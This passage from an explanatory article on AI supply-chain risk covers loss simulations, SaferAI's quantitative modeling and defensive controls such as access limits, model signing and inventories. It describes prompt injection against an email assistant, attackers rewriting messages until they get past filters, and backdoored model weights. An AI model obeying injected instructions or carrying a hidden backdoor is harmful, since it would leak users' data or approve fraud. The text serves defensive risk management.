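| A leak that costs more than $5 million | 0.4% |

The company can also multiply the chance by the cost in each run to get an expected loss. In 90 percent of runs, the loss is between $2,400 and $415,000. The median is $32,000, but a few runs with very large losses raise the average to $108,000.

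This difference can change a decision. Having employees approve every outgoing message might cost $30,000 a year in staff time and prevent 90 percent of leaks. If the company multiplied the two middle estimates, it would expect to save about $28,500 and would reject the approvals because they cost more than that. But the average saving over all the runs is about $97,000, more than three times the cost.

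The result depends heavily on the ranges. If the top of the cost range were $10 million instead of $5 million, the average expected loss would nearly double to $209,000. For a model of unknown origin, the chance of a backdoor might be anywhere from almost zero to 20 percent. A simulation would carry this uncertainty into its result, but it could show whether better information about the chance or the cost would help more.

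Researchers have started to use such models for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the organisation SaferAI, covers nine kinds of cyberattack in which criminals use AI as a tool. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the general method and cites an extension of FAIR.

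Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The results of the simulation based on their answers had a long tail, as in the email example, and the average was higher than at least three quarters of the results.

Expert ranges are useful only if the experts know how uncertain they are. When well-calibrated experts give 90 percent ranges, the true value falls inside the range about 90 percent of the time. The SaferAI researchers couldn't test this because nobody knows the true values, so they checked whether the experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was only 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that an expert was right, since the whole group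 could be wrong. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure, which was the value without AI, and gave an estimate that was a third of it.

The researchers also had a language model play five experts to make estimates for all nine scenarios. On ransomware, its probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6 percent on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

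The models' results suggested that the AI available in October 2025 had already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published them so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, which is harder with ratings such as "High" and "Medium".

### Measuring how often attacks succeed

A company can estimate one part of the likelihood by attacking its own system repeatedly. Suppose testers send the email assistant 200 emails containing injected instructions, and six of them work. The measured success rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. If the company adds a filter and repeats the test, it can see how much the filter helped. It can also rerun the test whenever the provider updates the model.

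A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk. If each email has an independent 3 percent chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The attempts may not be independent, though. The company learns much less from 200 emails based on the same ten prompts than from 200 different ones.

The greater difficulty is that attackers adapt. A filter may block all 200 test emails because its makers trained it on similar ones, but an attacker who notices the filter can rewrite the message until it gets through. Testers can imitate this by changing the attack after each failure, but their result still depends on their skill, time and budget. A success rate also doesn't measure how many people will try the attack. Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger could measure a success rate of zero even if the trigger works every time.

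### Controls that need no ranking

Some precautions are sensible even if nobody can estimate the chance of an attack. The clearest is to limit a model's access. An email sorter that can't send messages or approve payments can't leak the mailbox or pay a fraudster, even if its weights contain a backdoor. It could still mark a fraudulent invoice as safe, so someone has to check payments separately.

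Limits help with ordinary flaws too. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that taking a system off the public internet can give an agency more time to fix 76.7 percent of the system's CVEs. But limits usually make systems less convenient. An assistant that can't send mail is less useful, and employees who must approve a hundred messages a day may stop reading them.

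Model signing helps a company check where a model's files came from. The publisher calculates a digital fingerprint of the files and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files haven't changed since the key's owner signed them. This can catch a tampered copy on another hosting site, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted or failed to notice before signing.

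A signature also doesn't stop a publisher from replacing a harmless model with a malicious one, because the publisher can sign both. To catch this, a company has to store the fingerprint of the version it approved and refuse any version that doesn't match. This check would have blocked the changed files in the Hugging Face campaign where attackers activated their models after publishing them.

CISA (2022) describes a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a machine-readable inventory of software components and their dependencies. An SBOM shows where an organisation uses each component and so where it might be at risk. A related document called a VEX can show whether a known flaw actually affects the organisation.

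Starlette, a web framework with a flaw on CISA's list, shows why dependencies matter. Forkast notes that it underlies LiteLLM, the model-serving program vLLM, and servers that connect models to tools. A company may run several copies that nobody chose to install. For models, the inventory should also record the original model, any later training and the datasets used, as far as the publisher discloses them. The company can then see whether two products depend on the same weights. However, somebody has to keep the inventory up to date, and an incomplete one can give false reassurance.

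These controls answer several supply-chain questions that a score can't:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the named publisher release this file? | A signature, unless someone has stolen the key |
| Is it the same file that we approved? | A stored fingerprint |
| Which of our applications use this model or library? | An inventory |
| What could an attacker do through the model? | A list of its permissions and tools |
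| Does the model contain a backdoor? | None of these |

Most companies will need more than one method, because they face different kinds of decision:

| Decision | Method | What it requires | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon to fix a published flaw | SSVC | Answers about exploitation, exposure, automation and impact | Many AI problems have no CVE or patch |
| How to sort incoming reports of AI flaws | Severity classes by consequence | A known consequence | Microsoft's version omits poisoning and backdoors |
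| Which of thousands of CVEs to look at first | EPSS and the exploited list | A CVE number | They miss malicious releases and models without a CVE |
| Whether a costly safeguard is worth the money | Simulated losses | Ranges for frequency and cost | Nobody can give a narrow range for a hidden backdoor |
| Whether a defence or model update made attacks easier | Measured attack success | Repeated, varied tests | Attackers adapt, and testers don't know hidden triggers |
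| Whether to accept a new copy of a model | Signatures and stored fingerprints | A trusted key and a record of the approved version | The approved version may itself have a backdoor |
| Where to look when a component turns out to be unsafe | Inventory | Complete, current records | Publishers may not disclose a model's origins |
| What to let a model of uncertain origin do | Limits on its access | A list of the tools and data it needs | It can still give wrong answers within those limits |
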